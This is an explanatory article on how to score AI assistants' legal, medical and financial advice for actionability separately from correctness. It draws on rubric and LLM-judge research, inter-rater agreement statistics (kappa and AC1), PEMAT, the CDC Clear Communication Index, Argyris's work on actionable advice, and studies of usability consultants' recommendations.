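# Scoring the actionability of AI assistants' advice separately from its correctness

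## What does it mean to score an answer for actionability?

Actionability is how well a reader can tell from an answer what to do next and how to do it. Correctness is whether the answer's facts are true and its recommended steps are sound. Both matter when people take legal, medical or financial problems to an AI assistant. Evaluators often combine them into one judgement of overall quality, and it is unclear whether raters could score actionability by itself.

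Suppose that a tenant moved out of a flat on 1 March and that the landlord has kept the $1,200 deposit. The flat is in an imagined place where the law gives landlords 30 days to return a deposit. On 10 April the tenant asks an assistant what to do. One possible answer is general:

> Landlords have to return deposits within a legal time limit. If yours has missed it, you may have legal options. You could speak to a tenants' organisation or a lawyer.

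Another is much more specific:

> Your landlord had until 31 March, so the money is overdue. I'd send this letter today and keep a copy: "I moved out on 1 March. The law gave you 30 days, until 31 March, to return my $1,200 deposit. Please pay me by 24 April. If you do not, I will make a claim." If your landlord doesn't pay by then, you have two options. The city's mediation service is free and takes about a month, but your landlord can refuse to take part. Small-claims court costs $60 and takes about three months, and it can order your landlord to pay.

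Both answers are correct for the imagined place, so a lawyer who checked only the facts would pass them both. But the tenant cannot learn from the general answer whether the time limit has run out, what to write to the landlord or what a claim would cost. The specific answer gives a next step with a date, as well as a script, meaning wording that the user can say or send as it stands. It also sets out two choices (distinct courses of action) and the tradeoff between them (what the user gains and gives up by taking one over the other). Mediation saves $60 and about two months, but the landlord may never turn up.

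The general answer does include something a person can do ("Consider speaking to a lawyer"), but two careful raters might disagree about whether it counts as a next step.

### How evaluators score an answer

To turn the difference between the two answers into a number, an evaluator needs a rubric, which is a written list of qualities to score, called criteria, with rules for scoring each one. Rubrics come from education, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys their spread to the evaluation of language models, the systems behind AI assistants. The survey sorts rubrics by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric gives one overall judgement, such as a mark out of ten for the whole reply to the tenant. An analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, such as correctness and actionability, each from 1 to 5. An atomic rubric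 breaks quality into yes-or-no statements: the answer gives a date by which to act, the answer includes wording the tenant can send, the answer states what each route costs. PEMAT, a US government checklist already used in health communication to assess patient materials, is roughly of this last kind and has a separate scale for actionability.

The rater who applies the rubric may be a person or an LLM judge, which is a language model that scores text written by a person or another model. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of LLM judges. Its best judge, GPT-4, matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched one another. That result is now dated, and it is a raw percentage, not corrected for chance agreement. It also measures agreement about which answer people preferred,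 which is a looser question than whether an answer meets a particular criterion.

Zheng and colleagues also described two ways of using a judge that are still standard. In pairwise comparison, the judge compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer on its own. Pairwise comparison takes much more computation with many models, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Single-answer grading can miss small differences, and its scores are more likely to shift when the evaluator changes the judge model.

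For actionability, scoring a single answer has a clear advantage over comparing two. A tenant usually gets one answer and has to act on it, and a preference between two answers doesn't show whether either one gives the tenant anything to do. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a paper on marking students' mathematics, makes the same distinction, with pairwise ranking for collecting preferences and single-answer scoring for grading against a rubric.

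A forced choice can also produce a winner where there is hardly a difference. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judged the same pairs of answers both by scoring each answer separately and by picking the better one. The separate scores for the two sides differed on average by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale, with no significant overall gap. The judges still picked winners in the pairwise comparisons, and on many questions with nearly equal scores the winner changed when the comparison was run again. Neither model is current, so the size of the effect may well be different in today's judges. Human raters face the same underlying problem, because choosing the better answer doesn't show how much better it is.

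### Why one helpfulness score is not enough

If the evaluator dropped the criteria and had raters score "helpfulness" out of ten, the general answer might get a 5 because it is true but vague. A third answer might also get a 5 because it includes a ready letter and two clear routes but gives the legal limit as 60 days, which would make the tenant wait another month for no reason. The vague answer needs a next step and the other needs a factual correction, but nobody could tell that from the scores alone.

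Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) make the same argument from the developer's side in *Autorubric*, a software framework for rubric-based judging. Unlike a holistic score, separate scores show developers which criteria a system fails, so they can work on those, and show evaluators which criteria raters apply inconsistently. To test whether judges keep qualities apart, Rao and Callison-Burch built CHARM-100, a set of 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. Some deliberately combine conflicting qualities, such as a reply that is factually wrong but reads naturally, so a judge relying on a general sense of quality will score some of the qualities wrongly.

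*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) is a larger example that covers professional advice. In it, 182 legal and financial professionals wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 yes-or-no criteria, each with a weight between −10 and 10. Every criterion belongs to a category, and "Practical Utility", the category closest to actionability, is separate from "Legal Accuracy" and "Financial Accuracy". Models with similar overall scores differed a good deal by category. On the legal tasks, GPT-5 beat Grok 4 Fast Reasoning by more than 10% on procedural correctness, while Grok led by a wide margin on disclosing risks and ethical issues. The models of late 2025 also tended to do better on practical utility than on correctness, which a total score would not have shown. This pattern is worrying if users assume that a usable answer is also a sound one.

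However, raters may not judge the two criteria separately just because the form has a box for each. Under the halo effect, one impression of a text makes its scores on all criteria more alike, so a rater who admires the tenant's letter may mark the law as correct without looking it up. Rao and Callison-Burch try to limit this by having the LLM judge score each criterion in a separate call.

### Measuring agreement between raters

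A separate score for actionability is of little use if it depends on who happens to give it. Inter-rater agreement is how far independent raters give the same text the same score. Take the criterion "the answer gives at least one step that the user can take now", and suppose that two raters apply it to 100 answers with these results:

| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: yes** | 85 | 5 | 90 |
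| **Rater A: no** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The raters agree on 85 + 5 = 90 answers, so raw agreement is 0.90. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because two people who say yes to nearly every answer will agree most of the time even without reading them.

Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for that. Its chance term is the agreement to expect from two raters who work independently of each other while keeping their own rates of yes and no. Here each rater says yes 90% of the time. By chance alone they would both say yes to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the answers and both say no to 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which makes 0.82 in all. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was available beyond chance:

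kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Gwet's AC1 has the same form and a different chance term. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, assumed that raters guess only on the items they are unsure of and classify the rest with certainty. If at least one rater is guessing by the toss of a coin, the two will agree half the time, so chance agreement is half the probability that a guess occurs. Nobody can observe that probability. Gwet approximated it by how evenly the ratings spread over yes and no, using the variance p(1 − p), where p is the average rate of yes, divided by its largest possible value of one quarter. That gives 4p(1 − p), and half of it is 2p(1 − p). With p at 0.9 the chance term is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and so:

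AC1 = (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.72 / 0.82 = 0.88

The same 100 pairs of scores therefore give a kappa of 0.44 and an AC1 of 0.88, only because the chance terms differ (0.82 for kappa and 0.18 for AC1). Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, explain why these terms move in opposite directions. When both raters pass the same share p of answers, AC1's chance term, 2p(1 − p), is the probability that two independent raters would disagree, while kappa's is the probability that they would agree. As p rises above one half, expected agreement rises and expected disagreement falls, so for the same raw agreement kappa drops and AC1 goes up. If the raters had both said yes on 45 answers, both said no on 45 and split evenly on the other 10, both chance terms would have been 0.50 and both coefficients 0.80.

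Published studies show the same pattern as the worked example. In *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), pairs of clinicians diagnosed personality disorders. On antisocial personality disorder, one pair agreed on 17 of 19 patients, but kappa was 0.44 and AC1 was 0.87. The gap was wider in *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), where three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether each had randomised individuals or communities. Raw agreement was 84%, but kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. Statisticians call low kappa despite high agreement the kappa paradox. Both papers recommend using AC1 instead, though Gwet co-authored the first.

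Vach and Gerke are not persuaded, and their counterexample is hard to answer. If two raters each pass 90% of the answers, their lowest possible agreement is 80%, because each fails only 10% and they can disagree on at most 20%. At that minimum, kappa is −0.11 but AC1 is still 0.76. Two raters who passed 90% of the answers at random, without reading them, could expect an AC1 of about 0.78. In Zec and colleagues' own data, evaluators similarly reached an AC1 of 0.78 on the design of the trials, yet the paper attributes the lopsided scores partly to evaluators lacking the expertise to recognise the less common designs.

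So neither number is simply the true one. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that chance agreement is never observed. It is calculated from a model of how raters would have scored without any real agreement, and kappa and AC1 use different models. On the usual scale for kappa, 0.44 is "moderate" and 0.88 would be "almost perfect", but Vach and Gerke object to applying those labels to AC1 at all. Both statistics also depend on which items are in the sample. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026), four AI systems classified company filings, and changing which documents counted raised kappa and lowered AC1 for all six pairs of systems.

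In the table, at least one rater failed 15 of the 100 answers, but both failed only 5 of those. The raters are therefore not yet very good at finding the answers that leave a tenant with nothing to do, and for that purpose the kappa of 0.44 is a fairer measure than the AC1 of 0.88. They do rather well at estimating what share of answers pass, since both arrive at 90%. An evaluator who publishes all four counts lets readers judge the raters for either purpose.

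Graded scores need other coefficients. Weighted kappa (Cohen, 1968, *Weighted kappa*) gives partial credit for near misses, so a 4 against a 5 is penalized less than a 1 against a 5. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and with missing scores. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines it as one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Giving credit for near misses can change measured agreement considerably. On the four graded criteria of CHARM-100, Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference score exactly 38–58% of the time but came within one step of it 85–93% of the time.

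### Reliability and validity

Agreement is evidence of reliability, meaning that a text gets the same score no matter who scores it or when. A score is valid if it measures the quality it claims to measure, and researchers call evidence for this "construct validity". A score can be reliable without being valid. Suppose both raters had passed every answer with a numbered list and failed every answer without one. They would agree perfectly, and kappa and AC1 would both be 1. But the score would measure formatting, and the tenant's letter would fail because it has no list.

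No statistic that uses only the scores can expose such a mistake, as *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* shows in a short proof. If all the systems overlook the same clause in a filing, their outputs are the same as if the clause did not exist and every system were right. A standard statistical model for inferring the truth from several raters failed to expose the mistake too, and put the chance that a unanimous "no" was wrong at less than one in 10,000.

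The gap also appears when evaluators try to improve a rubric. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying the wording made LLM judges agree more with one another but no more with people. A single judge can also be consistent but wrong, so *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) measures a judge's agreement with its own earlier scores separately from its agreement with human ratings.

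The usual outside check on an LLM judge is to compare its scores with people's. On 101 PRBench tasks, GPT-4.1 as judge agreed with legal and financial experts at a kappa of 0.61, while the experts agreed with each other at 0.59. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) treats human agreement as the practical ceiling for an LLM judge on subjective rubrics, since a judge is unlikely to agree with people more than they agree among themselves. But human raters can also share a mistake. If they all call the specific answer actionable, they are still predicting what a tenant would make of it. A more direct test is to give tenants the answer and see whether they can explain what they would do next.

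## How does health communication define and measure actionability?

Health organisations often check their leaflets with readability formulas, which estimate a school grade from the length of words and sentences. But patients can find a leaflet easy to read and still have no idea what to do. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) therefore funded the development of the Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT). Its developers searched 41 existing instruments and guides for ideas, and they reported that no earlier tool had measured actionability.

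PEMAT gives a material separate scores for understandability and actionability. *The Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT) and User's Guide* (Shoemaker, Wolf and Brach, 2013) defines a material as understandable when people of any background and level of health literacy (the ability to find, understand and use health information) "can process and explain key messages". The material is actionable when the same people "can identify what they can do based on the information presented". A material can meet this definition of actionability even if patients never take the step they identify, or if the step is a bad one.

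### The seven actionability items

PEMAT has a version for videos and other audiovisual materials and a version for anything that can be printed, which would include a chatbot's written answer. The printable version has 17 items for understandability and seven for actionability. On AHRQ's current scoring form, the actionability items run from 20 to 26:

| Item | The material... | Is "not applicable" allowed? |
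|---|---|---|
| 20 | clearly identifies at least one action the user can take | No |
| 21 | addresses the user directly when describing actions | No |
| 22 | breaks down any action into manageable, explicit steps | No |
| 23 | provides a tangible tool, such as a menu planner or checklist, wherever one could help the user act | No |
| 24 | gives simple instructions or examples for calculations | Yes, if there are no calculations |
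| 25 | explains how to use its charts, graphs, tables or diagrams to take action | Yes, if there are none |
| 26 | uses visual aids wherever they could make the instructions easier to act on | No |

The rater gives 1 point for "agree" and 0 for "disagree". Items that the rater marks "not applicable" drop out of the calculation:

actionability score = (points received / number of applicable items) × 100

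The raters are meant to be professionals, such as nurses or health librarians, who consider each item from a patient's point of view. Shoemaker and colleagues give them examples of what passes and what fails. On item 20, an instruction to make sure that children wear helmets whenever they cycle passes, while a statistic about cyclists killed without helmets fails. On item 22, "Eat less salt" fails unless the text adds a limit of one teaspoon a day and suggests checking food labels and asking restaurants for low-salt options. Words such as "regularly" count against a text because readers can interpret them differently. Raters should generally agree with an item only if the material has the feature nearly all of the time (80–100%), and disagree if they notice an obvious place where it could have done better.

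Items 23 and 26 are more open-ended because their scores depend partly on what the rater can imagine. A rater who can think of a helpful tool or picture that the material lacks has to disagree with the item.

### Scoring a chatbot's answer

Suppose that a doctor has asked a patient to bring a week of home blood pressure readings to the next appointment, and that the patient asks a chatbot how to take them. It replies in plain text:

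> Take your blood pressure twice each morning and twice each evening for seven days. Before you start, sit for five minutes with your back supported and your feet flat on the floor. Put the cuff on your bare upper arm and rest that arm on a table, level with your heart. Don't talk during the reading. Wait one minute, then take the second reading. Write down all the readings and bring them to your appointment.

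A rater who follows the guide might score it like this:

| Item | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 20. Action | 1 | The patient should take readings and write them down |
| 21. Direct address | 1 | The answer speaks to "you" throughout |
| 22. Explicit steps | 1 | It gives the times, the position and the wait |
| 23. Tangible tool | 0 | A blank log for the readings would help |
| 24. Calculations | N/A | There are none |
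| 25. Charts and tables | N/A | There are none |
| 26. Visual aids | 0 | A picture of the arm position would help |

The answer scores three out of five points, or 60%. Many researchers treat 70% as the pass mark, so they would call it poorly actionable.

If the chatbot adds a checklist with a line for each reading, the answer gets a point for item 23 and its score rises to 4/5, or 80%, even though the advice hasn't changed. If the chatbot lays out the log as a table, item 25 also applies. The score is then 4/6, or 67%, if the chatbot doesn't explain how to fill in the table, and 5/6, or 83%, if it does.

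The same answer can also pass the threshold without being changed. One rater might reason that a chat window shows only text and mark item 26, on visual aids, "not applicable", which gives 3/4, or 75%. But the guide allows that option only for items 24 and 25, and raters must score every other item 0 or 1. Item 26 requires visual aids only where they could help, so another rater who couldn't think of a useful picture could agree with it, within the rules, and score the answer 80%.

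These jumps are large because each of the five items is worth 20 points. Five is a realistic number of items for scoring chatbot answers. *Evaluating ChatGPT’s Effectiveness for Arabic Dry Mouth Patient Education* (2026), for example, used five actionability items and a 70% cutoff.

Over a large set of materials, the "not applicable" option may matter less. Furukawa, Okuhara and colleagues (2022), in *Translation, Cross-Cultural Adaptation, and Validation of the Japanese Version*, rescored their materials twice, counting every "not applicable" item first as a pass and then as a failure. The distribution of overall scores was almost the same both times. This is reassuring for averages, but an overall score draws on many more items than the actionability score of one short answer. The blood pressure answer would get 5/7 (71%) if the two missing items counted as passes and 3/7 (43%) if they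 counted as failures.

### How the developers tested agreement

PEMAT's developers needed four rounds of testing to get raters to agree reasonably well. In the first, eight raters used only the form to score 16 materials in English and Spanish on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Their agreement was poor. The developers then dropped the Spanish materials and reduced the scale to "agree" and "disagree". Twelve new raters scored 12 materials, but agreement was still low, so the developers wrote the user's guide. In the last two rounds, two raters used the guide to score 46 materials on 33 topics. During the fourth round, these raters also scored four materials each and discussed their disagreements.

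By the end, raters agreed on 82% of the actionability ratings on average, with a kappa of 0.58 and an AC1 of 0.75. For printable materials alone, the figures were slightly lower, at 80%, 0.54 and 0.72.

It is hard to tell which of the changes helped, because the final pair of raters had a simpler scale, a full guide and a discussion of difficult cases, and two people may also agree more easily than twelve. The developers describe their raters as untrained, but all of them worked for organisations on the project team and had research or clinical experience, and the last two had also discussed difficult cases. AHRQ now recommends a similar process when there are several raters. They should score the same two materials independently, discuss the items on which they differ, check the guide, and repeat this with more materials until they agree on most items.

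The averages also hide large differences between the items:

| Item | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20. Action | 74% | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| 21. Direct address | 88% | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 22. Explicit steps | 76% | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 23. Tangible tool | 86% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 24. Calculations | 86% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 25. Charts and tables | 81% | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| 26. Visual aids | 81% | 0.64 | 0.74 |

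The item with the lowest kappa is the most basic one, whether the material identifies any action at all. The developers' expert panel had agreed to drop every item with a kappa below 0.40, but it kept this one because of its strong theoretical basis. The exception is understandable, since a measure of actionability needs to cover whether there is an action, but it doesn't make the item more reliable. The kappa paradox can't fully explain the low value, because raw agreement was also the lowest of the seven items, with the two raters disagreeing on about a quarter of the materials.

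Raters could differ in this way over the general answer to the tenant, which closes by suggesting a tenants' organisation or a lawyer. They would then also differ on item 21, which covers direct address, because the guide requires a "disagree" rating there when a text describes no action. With five applicable items, their scores would be 40 points apart because of a single sentence.

This dependence between items also weakens another of the developers' results. They found an average correlation of 0.86 between individual actionability items and the total score, and took this as a sign that the scale is consistent. Some of that correlation comes from the dependence, since a text that fails item 20 has to fail item 21 as well.

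### Later evidence on agreement

In *Interrater reliability of the Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT)*, Vishnevetsky, Walters and Tan (2018) independently tested the tool on 110 materials (80 print and 30 audiovisual), each scored by two raters. Median agreement between raters (AC1) was 0.93 for actionability items and 0.92 for understandability items, well above the developers' averages of about 0.75. Most raters (92%) found PEMAT easy to use. However, eight items had an AC1 below 0.81, and Vishnevetsky and colleagues suggest amending the weaker items.

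The improvement may be smaller than it looks. A median is less sensitive than an average to a few weak items, and AC1 rises when nearly all materials get the same rating. An AC1 of 0.93 could therefore mean that the raters are good at telling materials apart or that the materials hardly differ.

In the Japanese study, Furukawa and colleagues' raters gave matching ratings on item 20 for every leaflet, for a kappa of 1.00. But 158 of their 160 ratings were "agree", so that kappa depends on a single leaflet that both raters failed. The videos are a better test because 12 of their 90 ratings were "disagree", and kappa was still 0.81. So raters can apply the item consistently, at least to materials about preventing common diseases. However, these raters agreed poorly in the first round and needed a second with a revised guide.

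### Do readers of high-scoring materials know what to do?

The developers also tested PEMAT on the public. This was unusual, since most developers compare such tools only with other tools or expert opinion. They recruited 47 US adults, excluding anyone with much experience of the topics, and chose 12 materials, six about colonoscopy and six about asthma and inhalers. Each person read or watched one randomly chosen material on each topic, so about eight people saw each material. An interviewer then asked questions to check whether they had understood the material and knew what actions to take, and had them rate from 1 to 10 how easy it was to act on. Participants had as much time as they wanted and could look back at the material.

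People who saw materials rated actionable on PEMAT got 76% of the questions about actions right, compared with 63% for materials rated poorly actionable. They also found the actionable materials easier to act on, giving them an average rating of 8.9, compared with 7.7 for the others. Across the materials, PEMAT actionability scores correlated at 0.87 with the share of correct answers. For understandability, the correlation was only 0.12.

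The developers suspect that the understandability result was so weak because their readers were too capable. They had tried to recruit people with less education, but all 47 had adequate health literacy, and with unlimited time they could work out the meaning of a badly written text. That would also explain the actionability result, because readers can't recover a missing instruction, however hard they try. But the sample didn't include people with low health literacy, even though the definition of actionability explicitly covers them.

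The evidence is weaker for printed text, which is closest to a chatbot's answer. Readers of actionable printed materials got 74% of the questions right, against 63% for the others, but with so few materials the difference was not statistically significant. Readers rated the two sets almost equally easy to act on, at 8.6 and 8.5. Across the printed materials, PEMAT scores correlated at 0.96 with correct answers but at −0.10 with these ratings. Both correlations are imprecise because they rest on at most six materials. Still, they are a reason for caution about using users' ratings of how easy an answer was to act on as a measure of what they learned from it.

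Furukawa and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 1,599 people in the final analysis. They randomly assigned participants in one study to a high-scoring or low-scoring leaflet on healthy eating, and participants in another to a high-scoring or low-scoring video on staying mobile in old age. The high-scoring leaflet got an average actionability rating of 6.04 out of 10 and the low-scoring one 5.49, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Participants' confidence in carrying out the advice rose more with the high-scoring leaflet and video than with the low-scoring ones, but the difference was statistically significant only for the videos.

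Although the sample was large, each comparison involved only two materials. The better leaflet may have done well for reasons that PEMAT doesn't measure, such as a more appealing topic or design. The analysis also left out people who failed attention checks or didn't finish, which left 799 of the 1,526 people randomised in the leaflet study. The result therefore applies to attentive readers, who may not be typical of people given a leaflet in a waiting room.

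Neither study measured behaviour. The developers showed that people could say what to do, which is what their definition requires, but didn't check whether the 47 participants later arranged a colonoscopy or used an inhaler properly. Furukawa and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own study, and used confidence as a substitute because it tends to predict behaviour.

### Where the 70% threshold came from

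The developers introduced the 70% threshold to sort materials into high and low groups for the public test. They acknowledged that it had no empirical basis and left it to later research to find a better one. The test can't justify the threshold, because a difference between the two groups' average results doesn't show that readers start to do better at 70% rather than at 55% or 85%. Several materials also scored close to the threshold. The user's guide contains no pass mark. Shoemaker and colleagues tell raters only that higher scores are better, and that with experience raters may get a sense of what counts as exceptionally good or poor.

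Other researchers nevertheless came to treat the 70% cutoff as official. *Web-Based Patient Educational Material on Osteosarcoma* (2022) presents it as a minimum that the developers established. Furukawa and colleagues and Shan, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *The Chinese Version of the Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool*, also attribute it to the developers without mentioning its weak basis. The cutoff has since appeared in research on chatbots, where *Comparative evaluation of large language models for esophageal cancer patient education* (2026) treats a score of 70% or more as generally acceptable. However, *Comparative analysis of the effectiveness of microsoft copilot artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) correctly notes that PEMAT has no set threshold.

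Researchers apply different cutoffs. The dry-mouth study requires more than 70%, while the oesophageal cancer study accepts exactly 70%. The difference wouldn't matter with one rater and five applicable items, because the rater can't give a score between 60% and 80%. But if two raters disagree on one item and give 60% and 80%, their average is 70%, so the answer passes under one rule and fails under the other. An evaluator would learn more from the item scores, which show whether an answer lacks a clear step or only a picture.

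### What PEMAT leaves out

PEMAT deliberately excludes accuracy. Shoemaker and colleagues instruct raters to set aside anything they already know about the subject and judge only what is in the material. If the blood pressure answer told the patient to hold the arm above the head, the readings would be too low, but the answer would still score 60%. This helps anyone who wants to score actionability separately from correctness, provided raters can ignore an error they have noticed. Shoemaker and colleagues also tell raters not to let their rating of one item affect another, which amounts to a warning against the halo effect. AHRQ advises users to check accuracy by other means and to try materials with some of their own patients, since a high score doesn't guarantee that a material will work.

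PEMAT also has no item for choices or tradeoffs. In the specific answer to the tenant, the letter would probably count as a tangible tool under item 23. But the answer wouldn't lose a point if the assistant left out the free mediation service and the $60 court fee. Similarly, a leaflet that clearly explains how to book one test can score 100% without mentioning that the patient could have a different test or none.

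The Clear Communication Index from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention is a checklist of 20 yes-or-no items for public health materials, with a pass mark of 90 out of 100 (CDC, 2014). According to *The CDC Clear Communication Index Is an Evidence-Based Approach to Clarity*, the research team began with more than 200 factors from the literature and narrowed them down through repeated testing. One item checks for a call to action, and three others check whether the material recommends a specific behaviour, explains why it matters to the audience and gives directions for carrying it out, including how often and for how long. PEMAT covers the directions but not why the behaviour matters.

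The Index is less useful than PEMAT for measuring actionability by itself because it combines everything into one score. A leaflet with no directions for following its advice and nothing about the risks could still score 90 and pass if it met the other 18 items. The Index also has a looser standard for an action. It counts a prompt to get more information as a call to action, so the advice to speak to a lawyer would probably qualify. On CDC's score sheet, the three items on behaviour apply only if the material recommends a behaviour, so a vague text can go unscored on them. Under PEMAT, a text with no action fails both item 20 and item 21.

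The Index has an item on whether a material covers both the risks and the benefits of the behaviour it recommends. One of CDC's examples is a warning that smoking may feel relaxing but harms nearly every organ in the body. This item is the closest either tool comes to assessing a tradeoff, but it concerns only the recommended behaviour. A tenant deciding between mediation and court would need to know the benefits and drawbacks of both.

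## What do consultants and other professional advisers require of a recommendation?

Professional advice contains many instructions like "Eat less salt". A consultant may tell a company to build trust, and a clinical guideline may include a recommendation to do something "when necessary". Critics and researchers in several professions have tried to identify what such recommendations lack. Some of their instruments cover parts of actionability that PEMAT leaves out, such as when to act and which options are available.

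### Argyris's conditions for actionable advice

Chris Argyris, a Harvard professor of organisational behaviour, argued that most management advice describes a good result without the behaviour that would produce it. Argyris (1998), in *Organizational Behavior*, distinguishes a policy, which is a solution to a problem, from actionable knowledge, which is "the actual behavior required to implement the solution". The advice should also lead to the consequences it specifies if people carry it out correctly.

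To use advice in everyday life, practitioners such as managers need to know what leads to what, how to carry it out and how to tell whether it is working.

Argyris found little that met these conditions in the literature on organisational defensive routines, the habits by which people at work avoid embarrassment and hide its causes. Scholars advised government officials to negotiate, decentralise and reduce red tape. Executives advised one another to get good people and to be polite but candid. Argyris complained that managers had heard this advice before and still didn't know how to follow it or how to make sure it did any good, though he didn't object that it was false.

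His longest example starts from sound research, a classic 1941 experiment in which psychologists let children become attached to some toys and then put a barrier between them and the toys. Mild frustration could make the children more creative, but with more frustration they regressed and some of their behaviour became aggressive. It seems obvious that managers should therefore avoid frustrating their staff too much.

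Argyris then imagines a manager who has to refuse some requests in a meeting to divide up a scarce budget. The children's barrier was obvious, but in the meeting it's unclear whether the refusal, the manager's tone or something else would cause the frustration. The lesson doesn't cover how firmly to refuse or what to say. The manager also can't easily tell whether frustration is rising, because staff may give a safe answer if asked, and a questionnaire could annoy them further.

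Advice that specifies behaviour might look like this invented example:

> Before you announce the budget, speak privately to each person whose request you are refusing. Say: "I can't fund a second analyst this year because the money has to go on safety repairs. What would you need to drop?" Then ask them to explain the decision back to you. If they can't, go through it again.

A manager could do this tomorrow, but Argyris wouldn't call it actionable unless it reduced people's frustration. His definition is stricter than PEMAT's and combines actionability with correctness. By his test, the answer that gave the tenant a ready letter and the wrong legal limit would not be actionable. An evaluator who wants two separate scores can keep Argyris's requirement of specific behaviour and use the correctness score to judge whether that behaviour works.

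Argyris criticised best-selling business books in *Flawed Advice and the Management Trap* (2000). According to Thinkers50's *Chris Argyris (1923-2013)*, his targets included Stephen Covey and John Kotter, and he found such advice "too full of abstract claims, inconsistencies, and logical gaps" to guide concrete action. In JPT's *Why Business Advice Is Often Bad Advice*, the engineer Howard Duhon summarises the book as arguing that actionable advice has to specify both actions and expected results. His example of advice that fails to do this comes from a well-known book on teams, which explains that trust develops when people "do the hard work to build trust" but never describes the work.

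Duhon also retells Argyris's case of a consulting team that reviewed its own failed project. The team's recommendations included putting someone in charge and allowing more time early on to think things through. Duhon objects that the person in charge could be anything from hands-off to a micromanager, and that "more time" has no meaning without an amount or a way to tell when it's enough. The consultants were writing for themselves, so ignorance of the client's business can't explain the vagueness.

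In a review with the same title as Argyris's book, *Flawed Advice and the Management Trap*, Coleman (2002) finds Argyris's method useful for assessing experts but points out that readers can apply it to Argyris too. In Coleman's view, Argyris never explains why people fear embarrassment so much, or what values would keep them behaving as he recommends when a situation becomes threatening.

Argyris himself doubted that a clear description was enough. When he gave the directors of a consulting firm a map of the behaviour behind their office politics, some thought they could now change it. Recordings of the discussion showed them repeating the same behaviour, and they improved only after practising on their own cases. A script can spare the tenant from composing a letter, but it may help less in a tense conversation with the landlord.

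Argyris defines actionable advice but doesn't provide a validated scale. *On misdirecting management* (2002) similarly dismisses many management gurus' maxims as platitudes. These works criticize selected authors and don't rate a sample of consultants' reports, so they can't show how common vague advice is in management consulting, or whether two readers would agree on which advice is vague.

### How usability consultants' recommendations scored

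Usability consultants, who look for problems in websites and software and recommend changes, provide firmer evidence. In a 2003 exercise, 17 professional teams independently evaluated the website of the Hotel Pennsylvania in New York. Nine teams tested it with users and eight relied on expert review. The organisers asked for a short description of a solution to each problem if the team was reasonably sure it would help.

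Molich, Jeffries and Dumas (2007), in *Making Usability Recommendations Useful and Usable*, then rated the recommendations. They chose the six problems that at least ten teams had reported, which left little doubt that the problems were real, and scored the 84 resulting comments on two scales from 1 to 5. "Usefulness" was whether the idea would solve the problem without causing others, which is close to correctness. "Usability" was whether the recommendation communicated precisely, and in reasonable detail, what the product team should do, which is close to actionability. When scoring usability, the raters assumed the idea was good.

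Some recommendations did well on one scale and badly on the other:

| Problem | Recommendation | Usefulness | Usability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guests try to click on the credit card logos | Change how the logos look, to discourage clicking | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Guests try to click on the credit card logos | Remove the logos | 1.3 | 5.0 |
| Guests don't understand the room type "Run_of_House" | Change the term to a meaningful one | 5.0 | 2.0 |
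| Guests don't understand the room type "Run_of_House" | Remove the room type | 1.0 | 5.0 |

Any developer could remove the logos, but guests would no longer see which cards the hotel accepts. Changing the room type's name was a good idea, but the team lost points for not suggesting a new name. If the developers hadn't realised that the term was confusing, they might not think of a better one.

Fewer than two raters could recognise a recommendation in three of the comments, which left 81. Only 14 of these (17%) averaged 4 or more on both scales, and 34 (42%) averaged at least 3 on both. Sixteen scored below 2 for usability and 14 below 2 for usefulness. Eight of the 17 teams had no recommendation that reached 4 on both scales, although the teams averaged 15 years of experience.

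The request for short descriptions can't fully explain these results, because the raters allowed for it. Nine teams also said they had written their recommendations as they normally would, though six would have spent more time on them in a real project. In a later exercise, CUE-7, experienced specialists wrote recommendations for six typical problems. According to UXPA Magazine's *Recommendations on Recommendations*, some of their recommendations were not actionable either.

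Teams with good ideas did not necessarily explain them well. One team averaged 3.6 for usefulness and 1.8 for usability, while another averaged 2.1 and 3.9. Across the 17 teams, the correlation between the two averages was only about 0.17.

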